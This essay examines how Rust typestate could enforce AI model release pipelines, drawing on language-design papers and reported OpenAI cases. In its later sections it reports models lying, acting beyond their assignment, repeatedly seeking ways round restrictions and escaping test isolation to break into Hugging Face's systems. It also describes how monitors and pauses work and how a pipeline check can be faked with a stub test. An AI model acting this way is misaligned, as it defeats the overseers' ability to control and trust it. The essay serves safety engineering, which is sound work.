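The code for returned orders used an enum for every outcome of a step, including technical errors. Two developers disliked this, and one suggested keeping the enum for outcomes that belong to the business process and using `Result`, Rust's standard type for errors, for problems such as a database crash. Evaluations need the same distinction. If a test server crashes, the model hasn't failed the test, but the safeguard test in the Rust pipeline can return only `Passed` or `Failed`. It needs a third outcome that returns the model in its earlier state so the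 team can rerun the test.

The newtype for discount tags wraps a text that describes a selection of products. It is called `ValidatedDreson`, after Otto's name for these texts, but a value of that type may not have passed validation. Some of the systems that use the component send invalid test values, so the function that creates the newtype also takes a list of exceptions from the calling code and accepts anything on it. In a release pipeline, a parameter like this would let any caller approve any checkpoint without changing the module that defines the states.

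### Purposes as states

The published work most similar to a release rule concerns data protection. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. *A Typestate Approach to Purpose-aware Programming* (Montas, Gollamudi and colleagues, 2026) presents a language, PurPL, that records these purposes in the type of each piece of data.

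A file's state is either open or closed, but in PurPL the state is a set of purposes. The `grant` operation adds a purpose to the set and `revoke` removes one. Each function declares which purposes its arguments must have.

In the main example, a hospital patient joins a research trial on obesity. The program grants the trial's purpose to the patient's identifier and obesity status. If a programmer mistakenly passes the enrolment function a record about sexually transmitted diseases, the type checker rejects the program because that record doesn't have the trial's purpose. When the trial ends for the patient, another function removes the purpose from the data, and any later line that enrols the patient again fails to type-check.

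A function usually doesn't need to know what else its data is for, so PurPL has a placeholder for any other purposes in the set. The same notation could express a release rule:

```
void release(m : Model {| Biology, Cyber | others |}) { ... }
```

Here the set contains the evaluations the model has passed, and `others` stands for any further ones. This is tidier than the Rust pipeline's three flags, where a fourth evaluation would change the type in every function's signature. In PurPL, the functions for the existing evaluations could stay unchanged.

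Each purpose also has its own state, which can be not yet active, active, suspended or terminated. In the hospital example, the program suspends the trial when a certification expires, and the type checker rejects any attempt to enrol a patient until a later step reactivates the trial. The suspension affects every patient at once. A developer could represent a general halt on releases in the same way, provided the halt was written into the program's source code.

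After an `if`, the type checker keeps only the purposes that both branches leave in the set. This is more lenient than Strom's rule for NIL. But as in NIL, a purpose must be in the same state after both branches, because no state lies between active and suspended.

Montas and colleagues hope to prove that a PurPL program which passes the type checker never uses data for an undeclared purpose, but they have not yet proved any theorems about the language. They implemented the type checker in Haskell and tried it on the examples in their paper and a few others, including a social-media user who refuses advertising and a conference that hides authors' names from reviewers. It accepted and rejected the programs as intended. They did not find the annotations burdensome, but they have not yet studied how easily other programmers can use the language.

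They also describe several gaps. One arises when two references point to the same object, a problem that Rust's ownership rules prevent in the release pipeline. A program can also leak a fact indirectly, by testing it in an `if` and setting another variable to match. Similarly, a developer could get around a release rule by training a new model on an unapproved model's answers and releasing the new one.

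The largest gap in PurPL is that it doesn't restrict who may grant a purpose. `grant` only affects type checking, and the compiler can remove it from the finished program. It doesn't contact the patient or look up a consent form, so a programmer who writes that line is asserting that the patient agreed. The research institute's own code could grant itself access to the hospital's records, and the paper leaves rules about who has that authority to future work.

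PurPL also can't yet handle consent that is known only at run time, such as a click on a website. The planned solution is to let such programs compile and have the compiler insert a run-time check. Evaluation results arrive at run time too, so the safeguard test in the Rust pipeline returns an `Outcome`.

### Call order in machine-learning code

An earlier project, *Safe-DS* (Reimann and Kniesel-Wünsche, 2023), tried to check the order of steps in machine-learning programs. It designed a small language for data-science pipelines, where a typical ordering mistake is to ask a model for predictions before training it. Reimann and Kniesel-Wünsche considered giving untrained and trained models separate types, as the release pipeline does for untested and tested ones, but decided against it. Existing libraries such as scikit-learn train a model by changing it in place, so separate types would have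 meant redesigning the libraries. They would also have created too many types.

They chose behaviour protocols instead, which are patterns that describe the legal orders of calls, like the pattern `(r|w)*c` for an open file. The language has no loops or conditionals, so data flows through a program in a straight line, which makes such checks easier. But the paper's prototype didn't check call order, which they left for future work.

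Their other difficulty was Python. In a 2021 survey that they cite, over 84% of almost 26,000 data-science respondents used it regularly, and many of its libraries don't declare types. Safe-DS therefore relies on separate descriptions of the library functions, and if a description is wrong, the compiler may accept a program that fails when it runs. A release pipeline in Rust would have a similar problem if the evaluations were Python programs. The compiler could check that the pipeline called `test_capabilities`, but it couldn't check that the result the Python program returned to that function was correct.

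### Faults in the Rust compiler

The theorem about the Rust pipeline assumes that the compiler enforces Rust's rules correctly, but the compiler doesn't always do so. In *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound*, Sim, Ryu and Hong (2026) studied 30 reports, filed between January 2022 and September 2025, of programs that the compiler accepted but that users said it should have rejected.

Eleven of the 30 faults can lead to memory errors, such as using data after the program has discarded it. Another 17 are inconsistencies, in which the compiler accepts one program but rejects a very similar one. One of the other two could let a harmless change in a library break programs that depend on it, and the other could mislead a programmer about what a line of code does. Rust's developers had fixed 18 of the 30 by version 1.93, including seven of the eleven that can cause memory errors.

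In a release pipeline, a program that misreads memory could in principle treat an untested model as an approved one, as the earlier example with `transmute` did. A ban on unsafe code would not catch this error, because the program wouldn't contain the keyword `unsafe`.

One of the unfixed faults dates from a report in 2015. This program, adapted from the study's example, shows how it works:

```rust
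fn keep<'a>(_proof: &'static &'a (), text: &'a str) -> &'static str {
    text
}

fn escape<'a>(text: &'a str) -> &'static str {
    let f: fn(_, &'a str) -> &'static str = keep;  // should be an error
    f(&&(), text)
}
```

`'a` is a lifetime, and `'static` is the lifetime that lasts for the program's whole run. `keep` is legal because its first parameter can exist only if `'a` also lasts for the whole run. But when `escape` assigns `keep` to the variable `f`, the compiler fails to check that condition. `escape` can then take a reference to short-lived text and return it as if it were valid for the whole run. If the program uses the reference after the text has been freed, it reads memory that may hold something else.

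Ordinary code is unlikely to do this by accident. According to Sim and colleagues, the faults often need "peculiar combinations of multiple language features that developers rarely exercise in practice". On average, a fault was reported 1,291 days after the first compiler release that contained it, and the longest gap was 3,552 days. These gaps suggest that few programmers run into the faults, but also that the compiler contains others nobody has reported. The study probably missed some known faults too, because it relied on the labels attached to reports and left out experimental features.

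The basic release pipeline has little in common with the code that triggers compiler faults. Half of the faults involve associated types, a feature of Rust's interfaces that the pipeline's own definitions don't use. The version that ties reports to models is more similar to that code, because it uses lifetimes as names, and missing lifetime checks were the most common fault, with 14 cases. It also uses closures and functions that must work for any lifetime, both of which help to trigger some of the faults. None of the 30 fault reports is about branding, but the basic version is the safer choice for a team that doesn't need names.

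The proof that branding is safe concerns a mathematical model of Rust, so it doesn't rule out faults in the compiler that programmers use. Sim and colleagues examined three such models and found that none could represent any of the 30 faults.

Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and looks for undefined behaviour, detected the memory error in all eleven of the relevant examples. A team could test for such errors by running its pipeline under Miri with short stand-ins for the real evaluations. Someone could deliberately exploit a compiler fault to cheat, but anyone allowed to edit the release module could more easily add a function like `fast_track`.

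### A short program that runs a few times a year

Otto's product panel runs whenever customers browse the shop, so a mistake in the order of its steps would probably show up soon. A release pipeline might run only a few times a year, and the first run to expose a mistake could be the one that releases an untested model. Even a harmless mistake could be expensive if it stopped the program after several days of evaluations. Compile-time checking is therefore more valuable for a release pipeline than for most of the code in these studies. At the rate Heuer reports, it would add only about ten lines per stage, written once.

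That doesn't mean every pipeline needs typestate. One of Otto's developers thought it the wrong choice for both components, because their steps mostly ran in a straight line and the pattern is better suited to code with many branches. Heuer likewise found that the newtype brought improvements in almost every respect at little cost. A pipeline with three stages in a row could use one too:

```rust
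pub fn evaluate(weights: String) -> Result<ApprovedModel, HeldModel>
pub fn release(model: ApprovedModel)
```

`evaluate` would run both sets of tests and collect the reviewers' decision, and `release` would accept only what `evaluate` had approved. The compiler would still reject a program that released an untested model. It would not check the order of the steps inside `evaluate`, but a code reviewer could check that by reading the function, which is short. The full typestate version is worth using when the pipeline has branches, such as stricter safeguard tests for a high-risk model, or when different teams write different stages.

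None of these studies measures how many real mistakes typestate would prevent. A developer could make a rough estimate by reviewing its records of models that reached users too early and checking whether the compiler would have rejected the code responsible. Some of those cases may not have involved the pipeline's code.

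## GPT-4 in India in 2022: a copy outside the pipeline

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had a joint board to review new models before release, but Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval.

### A trial before the review

Microsoft and OpenAI set up their review process in 2021. Microsoft (2023) described it in a response for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review by their Deployment Safety Board before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". "Downstream deployment" presumably covers products like Bing, where one company builds on the other's model. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the process.

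The Indian trial first attracted attention in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a new version of Bing with a chatbot that insulted some users. Semafor found similar complaints from India on a Microsoft forum. In 2022 the chatbot had told one user that she was "irrelevant and doomed", and the customer service representative who replied to a complaint asked whether it was about Bing. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models".

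GPT-4 was first linked to the trial in June 2024, when Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times an account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval. He said the board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. He said the trial had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product, which came out in early 2023.

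After the article appeared, Microsoft withdrew the denial. Shaw said that Bing had run a "small flight that mixed in results" from an early version of what became GPT-4. A flight is a trial on some of a product's users. He added that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later.

That statement confirms that the trial happened and that the review came afterwards. It does not show how many people saw GPT-4's answers, or whether the complaints on the forum were about those answers or an older model's. The claim that the board did nothing is still based on Kokotajlo's account. OpenAI's comment to Roose was about its safety record in general and did not address India.

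Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz covered the trial in April 2026, in a New Yorker investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, an employee asks Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, whether she knows about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the reporters that it was "kind of completely ignored". Farrow and Marantz call the model an early version of ChatGPT, but Microsoft, which ran the trial, described it more specifically as an early GPT-4.

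Some later retellings are less reliable. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* places Microsoft's admission after the New Yorker article, but Roose's updated report already contained it. It also reports that OpenAI advised against the test and that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test at the time, which can both be true only if the advice came from someone below them.

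### Two references to one model

Typestate has had a version of this problem since the beginning. A second reference to an object is called an alias, and like the second reference to a closed file, it keeps its old type when the state changes. Suppose a language allows aliases, and two teams hold references to one approved model:

```
ours   : Model<Approved>
theirs = ours            // a second reference to the same model
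held   = hold(ours)      // reviewers withdraw their approval
release(theirs)          // compiles: theirs still has its old type
```

The obvious fix is for the compiler to update the type of `theirs` when `ours` changes. It would have to determine which variables are aliases, meaning that they refer to the same object, and this can depend on what happens when the program runs. *Typestate via Revocable Capabilities* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Strom and Yemini assumed a compiler could find all the aliases in advance, which is generally not feasible in a language with pointers. Some later researchers analysed whole programs at once to find the aliases, while others tracked states only for objects without aliases.

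Rust doesn't allow the copy. The line `theirs = ours` moves the model, so the compiler rejects the later call to `hold(ours)`. This is safe but restrictive, since two teams that both need the model have to keep handing it back and forth.

Borrowing relaxes the rule by letting an owner lend access temporarily. In Saffrich and colleagues' system, the owner splits a reference in two, lends one part and keeps the other. Each part carries a pattern of permitted operations. The type checker accepts the split only if everything the borrower may do, followed by everything the owner may still do, fits the original pattern. The borrower must also finish before the owner resumes.

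Let `t` stand for a test of a model, `a` for its approval and `r` for its release. A model that may undergo any number of further tests, then one approval and one release, has the pattern `t*ar`. The owner can lend `t*` and keep `t*ar`, because the borrower's tests followed by the owner's tests, approval and release still fit the pattern. The owner can't lend `t*r`, because the borrower could then release the model before anyone had approved it. The owner could also lend all of `t*ar` and keep nothing, which amounts to giving the model away.

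A loan like `t*` seems to suit a partner company, but somebody has to decide which operations count as tests. Microsoft called the Indian trial a test, but it was also a release because it showed the model's answers to the public. If the function behind `t` could send answers to Bing's users, the type checker would have allowed the trial.

Lending the model to a partner would also limit what the developer could do with it. A partner may want a model for months, and the developer can't stop work for that long. Rust lets several parties read a value at once, but the owner can't move it to a new state while any of them is still borrowing it. The developer couldn't put the model on hold until the partner had finished, even if its own tests had just found something dangerous.

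### Permissions that can be withdrawn

Jia and colleagues extended the compiler for Scala, another programming language, so that the owner can act first by calling a function that revokes a permission. From that point on, the compiler rejects any use of the permission, including through an alias. Functions that only use a permission don't revoke it, so ordinary code can share the object freely.

The compiler records which objects each variable might refer to. In the paper's example, a variable refers to one of two files, depending on a condition that the program tests at run time. Closing the first file makes that variable unusable, because it might refer to the closed file, but the second file stays available under its own name. Closing a file through the variable makes it and both files' own names unusable.

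Bing's flight had the same structure, since some results came from the early GPT-4 and others did not. In outline, a program that chose between two models would look like this:

```
served = if (in_trial) new_model else old_model
revoke(new_model)
serve(served)       // rejected: served may be new_model
serve(old_model)    // accepted
```

The compiler rejects the first call to `serve` because some of the users might be in the trial. The check doesn't depend on which users those are.

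Revocation alone would not stop a program from using one object's permission in place of another's. Jia and colleagues give the example of a function that is required to return a closed file, to guarantee that the program closes the file it was given. A careless programmer could meet this requirement by returning a new file that had never been opened. Jia and colleagues prevent this by making each permission's type depend on a particular object, so the permission to use file `f` has a different type from the permission to use file `g`. The names that tie reports to models in the Rust pipeline serve the same purpose.

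The work is still a prototype. Jia and colleagues tried it on files, database locks, web pages and communication protocols, and left a full proof of its safety for later. The prototype also can't revoke a permission stored in an object's field or in a variable that the program may reassign. A service that kept a changing table of its partners' permissions would probably run into that limit.

### Weights on a partner's servers

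All three remedies concern references inside a program that one compiler checks. A model's weights are a file, which a second company can run with its own program. Microsoft appears to have been able to do this. According to an agency report in Lokmat Times of a 2023 Wall Street Journal article, a few teams at Microsoft had access to the weights and code of OpenAI's models, though most did not. It is unclear from Shaw's statements how the early GPT-4 reached Bing. The trial may have used a copy at Microsoft or a connection to a model that OpenAI was running.

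Even if OpenAI had written its release pipeline in Rust, with private fields and no way to duplicate a `Model`, Microsoft's engineers would have loaded a copy of the weights into Bing's own software, which had no reason to import OpenAI's module. Their program would have contained no value of type `Model<Untested>`, so their compiler would have had nothing to reject. OpenAI's program would also have compiled, and its theorem would still have been true of every value in it.

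Revocation fails for the same reason. When the Scala compiler revokes a permission, it rejects later lines of the same program that need that permission. It sends no message to another company's servers, and it can't affect a program that is already compiled.

A copied file is in one respect worse than an alias. If two references point to the same object, a repair made through either one benefits both, but a copy is a separate object and needs its own repairs. For example, the New York Times added Microsoft's reversal to Roose's article, so anyone who follows a link to the original will find the new text, but the NZ Herald's reprint still has the denial. Similarly, if OpenAI had trained its GPT-4 to behave better after sending Microsoft an early version, Microsoft's copy would not have changed.

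The last step that OpenAI's compiler could have checked was the handover. A developer can make sharing a model with a partner a transition of its own, available only in certain states:

```rust
impl Model<Safeguarded> {
    pub fn share(&self, partner: &str) { /* ...send the weights... */ }
}
```

This would stop the developer's own code from sending out an untested model. It would also cause delays, because a partner needs early access to build a product and test its safeguards. If the developer allows sharing at an earlier stage, it depends on the partner to keep its promises. Microsoft did not follow its agreement with OpenAI on downstream deployment in this case. A developer that keeps the weights and serves the model from its own machines has more control, because it can check each request at run time.

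The approval that came later doesn't fit the pipeline either. No arrow leaves `Released` in the state graph, so a model can't go from there to `Approved`. To represent what happened in India, a programmer would have to add arrows from `Untested` to `Released` and from `Released` to `Approved`. The compiler would then accept the same sequence for every future model.

### Approval for a particular use

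Farrow and Marantz also found that some features of GPT-4 lacked the approval that OpenAI's directors had heard about. In the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, other people have since described similar gaps between what Altman said about reviews and what had happened. According to Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her its lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer accused Altman of releasing GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, without a safety review. That accusation is one side's claim, whereas Murati was describing her own conversation under oath.

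The finding about features exposes a weakness in the Rust pipeline, whose `Approved` state applies to the whole model even though reviewers may accept a model for one use and refuse it for another. Fine-tuning, for example, carries different risks from answering questions in a search engine, because customers train the model further on their own data and may weaken its refusals. With a single approved state, a program could launch both after a review of only the search use.

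A finer type makes each approval a separate value that names both the model and the use. This code extends the `evidence` module, in which every model has its own name, `'id`:

```rust
pub struct Search;        // one marker for each use
pub struct FineTuning;

pub struct Approval<'id, U> {
    name: Name<'id>,
    purpose: PhantomData<U>,
}

impl<'id> Named<'id> {
    pub fn review_search(&self) -> Option<Approval<'id, Search>> {
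        let agreed = true;   // stands in for the reviewers' decision
        agreed.then(|| Approval {
            name: Name(PhantomData),
            purpose: PhantomData,
        })
    }
    pub fn launch_search(&self, _: Approval<'id, Search>) { /* ... */ }
    pub fn launch_fine_tuning(&self, _: Approval<'id, FineTuning>) { /* ... */ }
}
```

`review_search` returns either an approval or nothing. A program that obtains an approval for search and tries to spend it on fine-tuning fails to compile:

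```rust
if let Some(approval) = model.review_search() {
    model.launch_fine_tuning(approval);   // rejected: mismatched types
}
```

For this to work, the module must also omit the old `release` function, which requires only a report and would let a program launch the model for any purpose.

The alternative is to record every approval in the model's own state, as the three evaluation flags are. With four uses, each approved or not, there are 2⁴ = 16 states. If reviewers also distinguish between staff, trial users and the general public, there are twelve combinations of use and audience, and 2¹² = 4,096 states. A wrapper for storing models in different states together would need a case for each. Separate approvals avoid this because they leave the model's type unchanged. They need only seven markers to cover the twelve combinations, four for the uses and three for the audiences.

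Separate approvals bring back a form of the aliasing problem. A program may obtain an approval on Monday and keep it until Friday. If the reviewers withdraw it on Wednesday, its type will still be that of a valid approval. Revocable permissions would help if the withdrawal were a step in the same program. If the reviewers made their decision outside the program, `launch_search` would have to check at run time whether the approval still stood.

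Some approvals are too narrow to encode as types. Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026) reports that Altman told staff in June 2026 that the US government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview of GPT-5.6. A programmer can write a marker for each use, because the uses are few and known in advance, but the customers are not known when the program compiles, so the code has to look each one up in a list before it grants access.

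## Three OpenAI models: hurried tests, a cancelled release and paused staff access

GPT-4 reached Bing's users in India through another company's software, so no check in OpenAI's own program could have stopped it. In three later cases, OpenAI ran the tests and made the decisions itself, which makes it clearer what a release pipeline like the one in Rust could have contributed.

### One week of tests for GPT-4o

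GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted, testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

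OpenAI disputed part of this. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted the timing had been "squeezed". The team had held rehearsals, booked human evaluators in several cities and warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

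Nobody in the report claims that OpenAI launched GPT-4o before the tests were complete. If OpenAI had used a program like the Rust pipeline to release the model, the program would have compiled, and the model's history would have been a valid path through the state graph. The employees complained about how little time the testers had, and the pipeline's types don't record testing time.

One part of OpenAI's preparation would suit typestate well. In April, the testing team agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Murati. If the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the pipeline, the plan would look like this:

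```rust
fn launch(latest: Model<Tested>, earlier: Model<Safeguarded>) {
    let chosen = match latest.test_safeguards() {
        Outcome::Passed(model) => model,
        Outcome::Failed(model) => { model.retire(); earlier }
    };
    chosen.approve().release();
}
```

Both branches have to produce a `Model<Safeguarded>`. If the earlier version had missed its safeguard tests, the branches would have different types and the program would not compile. Fallback code rarely runs, so a mistake in it could easily go unnoticed until someone needed it.

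### An evaluation that tests nothing

The pipeline would also compile if nobody tested the model at all. Its safeguard test calls a function named `safeguards_hold`, which could look like this:

```rust
fn safeguards_hold(_weights: &str) -> bool {
    true   // no test runs
}
```

The underscore marks the argument as deliberately unused, which prevents a compiler warning. The function therefore passes every model without testing it. GPT-4o's testers did real work, but a week of tests, a year of tests and this function all return the same type, so the compiler can't distinguish them. The `evaluate` function in the `evidence` module has the same fault, because it gives every model a score of 0.97.

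Programmers often write functions like this innocently, so that they can build the rest of a program first. Rust has a safer placeholder, `todo!()`, which compiles in a function with any return type but stops the program with an error if it is called. A pipeline with `todo!()` in place of a required test can't reach release.

A placeholder like this would have exposed a gap in OpenAI's policy. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model that reaches a Critical threshold to have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the framework did not specify those safeguards, because OpenAI intended to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI then classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity without having made the update. It had announced in August that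 it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework, but the group objects that it was improvising them when they were already needed.

A run-time check can catch an empty test. Before evaluating the candidate, the pipeline could run the same test on a model that ought to fail, such as one that engineers have trained not to refuse anything:

```rust
assert!(!safeguards_hold("known-unsafe-model"));
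```

The `assert!` line stops the program if the unsafe model passes, which it would with the function above. This check probably wouldn't catch a hurried evaluation, since even a quick test should find the faults of a deliberately unsafe model.

The pipeline could also set a minimum time for review, for example by recording an approval only after the reviewers have had the results for five working days. An engineer facing a launch date could shorten the five days to one, but whoever reviews edits to the release module could see the change.

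### GPT-6.1 Astra: completing a test and passing it

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision the same day. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting its own actions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model took actions beyond its assignment without asking permission.

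In the Rust pipeline, this result would be `Outcome::Failed`, and GPT-6.1 Astra would become a `Model<Held>`, which no later line of the program could release by mistake. But people had to choose the evaluations, read the results and decide that they were bad enough to cancel a launch. The compiler would only have checked that the program followed their decision.

The two cases also show why a state's name should make clear whether the model has finished a test or passed it. In the first version of the pipeline, `Tested` means only that the capability tests have finished, so a model with alarming results has the same type as one with reassuring results. In the version with `Outcome`, `Safeguarded` means the model passed. A programmer who read `Tested` as "passed" might write code that shares a dangerous model with a partner.

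The reasons Jain gave compare the model with its predecessor, and a comparison needs two reports. A function in the `evidence` module could require both:

```rust
pub fn no_worse(new: &Report<'_>, old: &Report<'_>) -> bool {
    new.score >= old.score
}
```

The reports come from different models, so the function has to accept reports with any two names. This means it also accepts them in the wrong order. If it is given the same report twice, the model passes because it compares equal to itself. The module could prevent both mistakes by giving reports on released models a separate type, such as `Baseline`.

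Choosing the standard is harder. If two models are equally honest, chance alone will give the newer one a lower score about half the time, so a developer would probably allow a small margin. With a margin of one percentage point, ten models in a row could pass while honesty fell by ten points in total. A fixed minimum score would limit the decline.

A comparison with an older model also depends on how safe that model was. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that on the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, that model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. A rule that compared GPT-6.1 only with GPT-6 would treat GPT-6's higher rate as acceptable.

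Jackson also reports that OpenAI plans to use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6. The pipeline would treat each version as a new checkpoint that starts as `Untested` and has to pass every stage. However, the checkpoint's type would not show that an earlier model with the same base had failed. `register` could take the earlier model's report as an extra argument, so that reviewers would know which results to check most carefully.

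### A company judging its own model

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel the release but objects to a private company making that decision alone. Companies have strong financial reasons to keep the best model on the market. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic because of the delay, and the news came the day before OpenAI's developer conference. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, its competitors may not, particularly those trying to catch up. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

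OpenAI cancelled a planned launch, which suggests that commercial pressure doesn't always lead to a release. But the decision is weak evidence of what another company would do, or what OpenAI would do with more at stake. The public also has only the company's account of the two failed evaluations.

In code, the objection is about what happens inside `approve`. A `Model<Approved>` has the same type whether one executive, a committee or a regulator approved it. A developer could make `approve` take a regulator's consent as an argument, but this adds no outside control if the developer's own module can create that consent. The regulator would have to supply the consent in a form that the developer can't forge.

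Even within OpenAI, advising and deciding are separate. OpenAI says that the Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders can then approve or reject the recommendation. A single `Approved` state hides whether they followed the advice. Two states would show it:

```rust
pub struct ApprovedAsAdvised;
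pub struct ApprovedAgainstAdvice;
```

The module could let a model in the first state go straight to release, and require a board committee's consent for a model in the second. That would be stricter than the framework, under which the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

### Paused access to a long-running model

A company that cancels a release must still decide whether its own staff may use the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems that appeared well before any release, after the company had given staff limited, monitored access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round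 it. Sometimes each step looked acceptable, but the sequence led to a result that nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged the misbehaviour they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later, in July 2026, reported no serious circumvention since.

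This evidence is encouraging but limited. The model acts partly at random, so a replay may not reproduce the original misbehaviour, and OpenAI itself judged how serious the remaining failures were. The company concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers also need monitoring and the ability to pause a model.

A release pipeline therefore needs a state for internal deployment, in which people are still learning what the model does. It also needs a way back:

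```
Research --> StaffUse --> Released
    ^          |  ^
    |          v  |
    +-------- Paused
```

A model in `Paused` can return to research or, if it does well enough in the new evaluations, to staff use. OpenAI could split `StaffUse` into two states, with an evaluation between them, to distinguish a small trial from wider access.

Letting a paused model return to staff use changes what the theorem about the pipeline guarantees. The theorem describes a model's whole history, so it can show that the model passed a test at some point. After a pause, reviewers need to know that the model has passed since the pause. Suppose the module had a `resume` function that returned a paused model directly to staff use. Every history would still be a valid path, and every model in staff use would still have passed its original tests, but the failures that caused the pause might remain.

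The version with three flags can express the stronger requirement by resetting a flag:

```rust
impl<B, C> Model<(B, C, Done)> {
    pub fn reopen_autonomy(self) -> Model<(B, C, Pending)> {
        self.relabel()
    }
}
```

After this call, the autonomy flag is pending, so a new autonomy test must come before any later release. The biology and cyber results stay valid, which saves work, but someone must judge that the incident doesn't cast doubt on them.

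### Adding a test after a model is in use

OpenAI's new evaluations did not exist when staff first got access. Adding an evaluation to the Rust pipeline would require a fourth flag. Programmers would have to update every function that mentions the other three, and the compiler would report an error for any they missed. A program that called `release` without running the new evaluation would no longer compile. This is one of the best reasons to use typestate in a pipeline whose rules change often.

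But the new rule applies only to programs compiled after the change. A service that is already running will keep offering the model to staff under the old rule until somebody stops it. Records of earlier results also need converting. The safe conversion marks the new test as pending for every existing model, which may mean pausing models that have caused no trouble.

Further training produces a new checkpoint, so the model that staff used after the pause was technically different from the one they had used before. The new checkpoint should enter the pipeline through `register` and be put through all the tests again. A backward transition suits cases where engineers improve only the safeguards and leave the weights unchanged.

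Those safeguards are a separate weak point because the monitor is not part of the weights. A transition to `StaffUse` could require a running monitor as an argument, and the compiler would then reject code that gave staff access without starting one. But if the monitor crashed later, the model's type would still be `Model<StaffUse>`.

### Stopping a model that people are using

Pausing access also has to affect programs that are already running. Rust's borrowing rules would delay the change of state while anyone was still using the model. Even without those rules, changing a type in the pipeline would not end a session on another machine.

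OpenAI handles this at run time with a central system called Control Room, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no way to stop. The delay arises because the infrastructure briefly stores the result of each permission check. If Control Room fails, output from frontier models in research also stops.

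An arrow from `Released` to `Paused` would make sense for a model that OpenAI offers as a service, because the company could stop answering requests. It would be misleading for a model whose weights OpenAI had published, because people who had downloaded the weights could keep using them after the program changed the type.

### A review before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages: research, staff use and release. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before staff use and another before release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

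| Stage | Use of the model | Checks before entry | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Real work, with access to the internet and company systems | Tests of alignment, and of whether monitors can detect unsafe actions | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Release | Use by people and organisations outside OpenAI | Further safety tests, a review of alerts from staff use, and outside testing of the most capable models | Alignment, filters and investigation after the fact |

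The order of these stages is easy to express in types. `release` would exist only for a model in staff use that had passed its second review. That review examines alerts from staff use, so its function could also require the log of those alerts as an argument. But names like those in the `evidence` module could not tie the log to the right model, because staff use and the review would probably happen weeks apart, in different runs of the program.

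Optional steps are harder to enforce. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group sometimes checks the decisions at each stage. If the policy doesn't specify when the group must check them, a programmer can't write a type that requires the check. The policy would need to state a condition, such as requiring a review whenever a model crosses a capability threshold.

The table lists no entry check for the research stage, but testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Rust pipeline lets any untested model go straight into its capability tests. A safer design would add an `Isolated` state and make the tests available only there. The transition into that state would need to test the isolation at run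 time, as OpenAI does by having teams of its own models try to break out.

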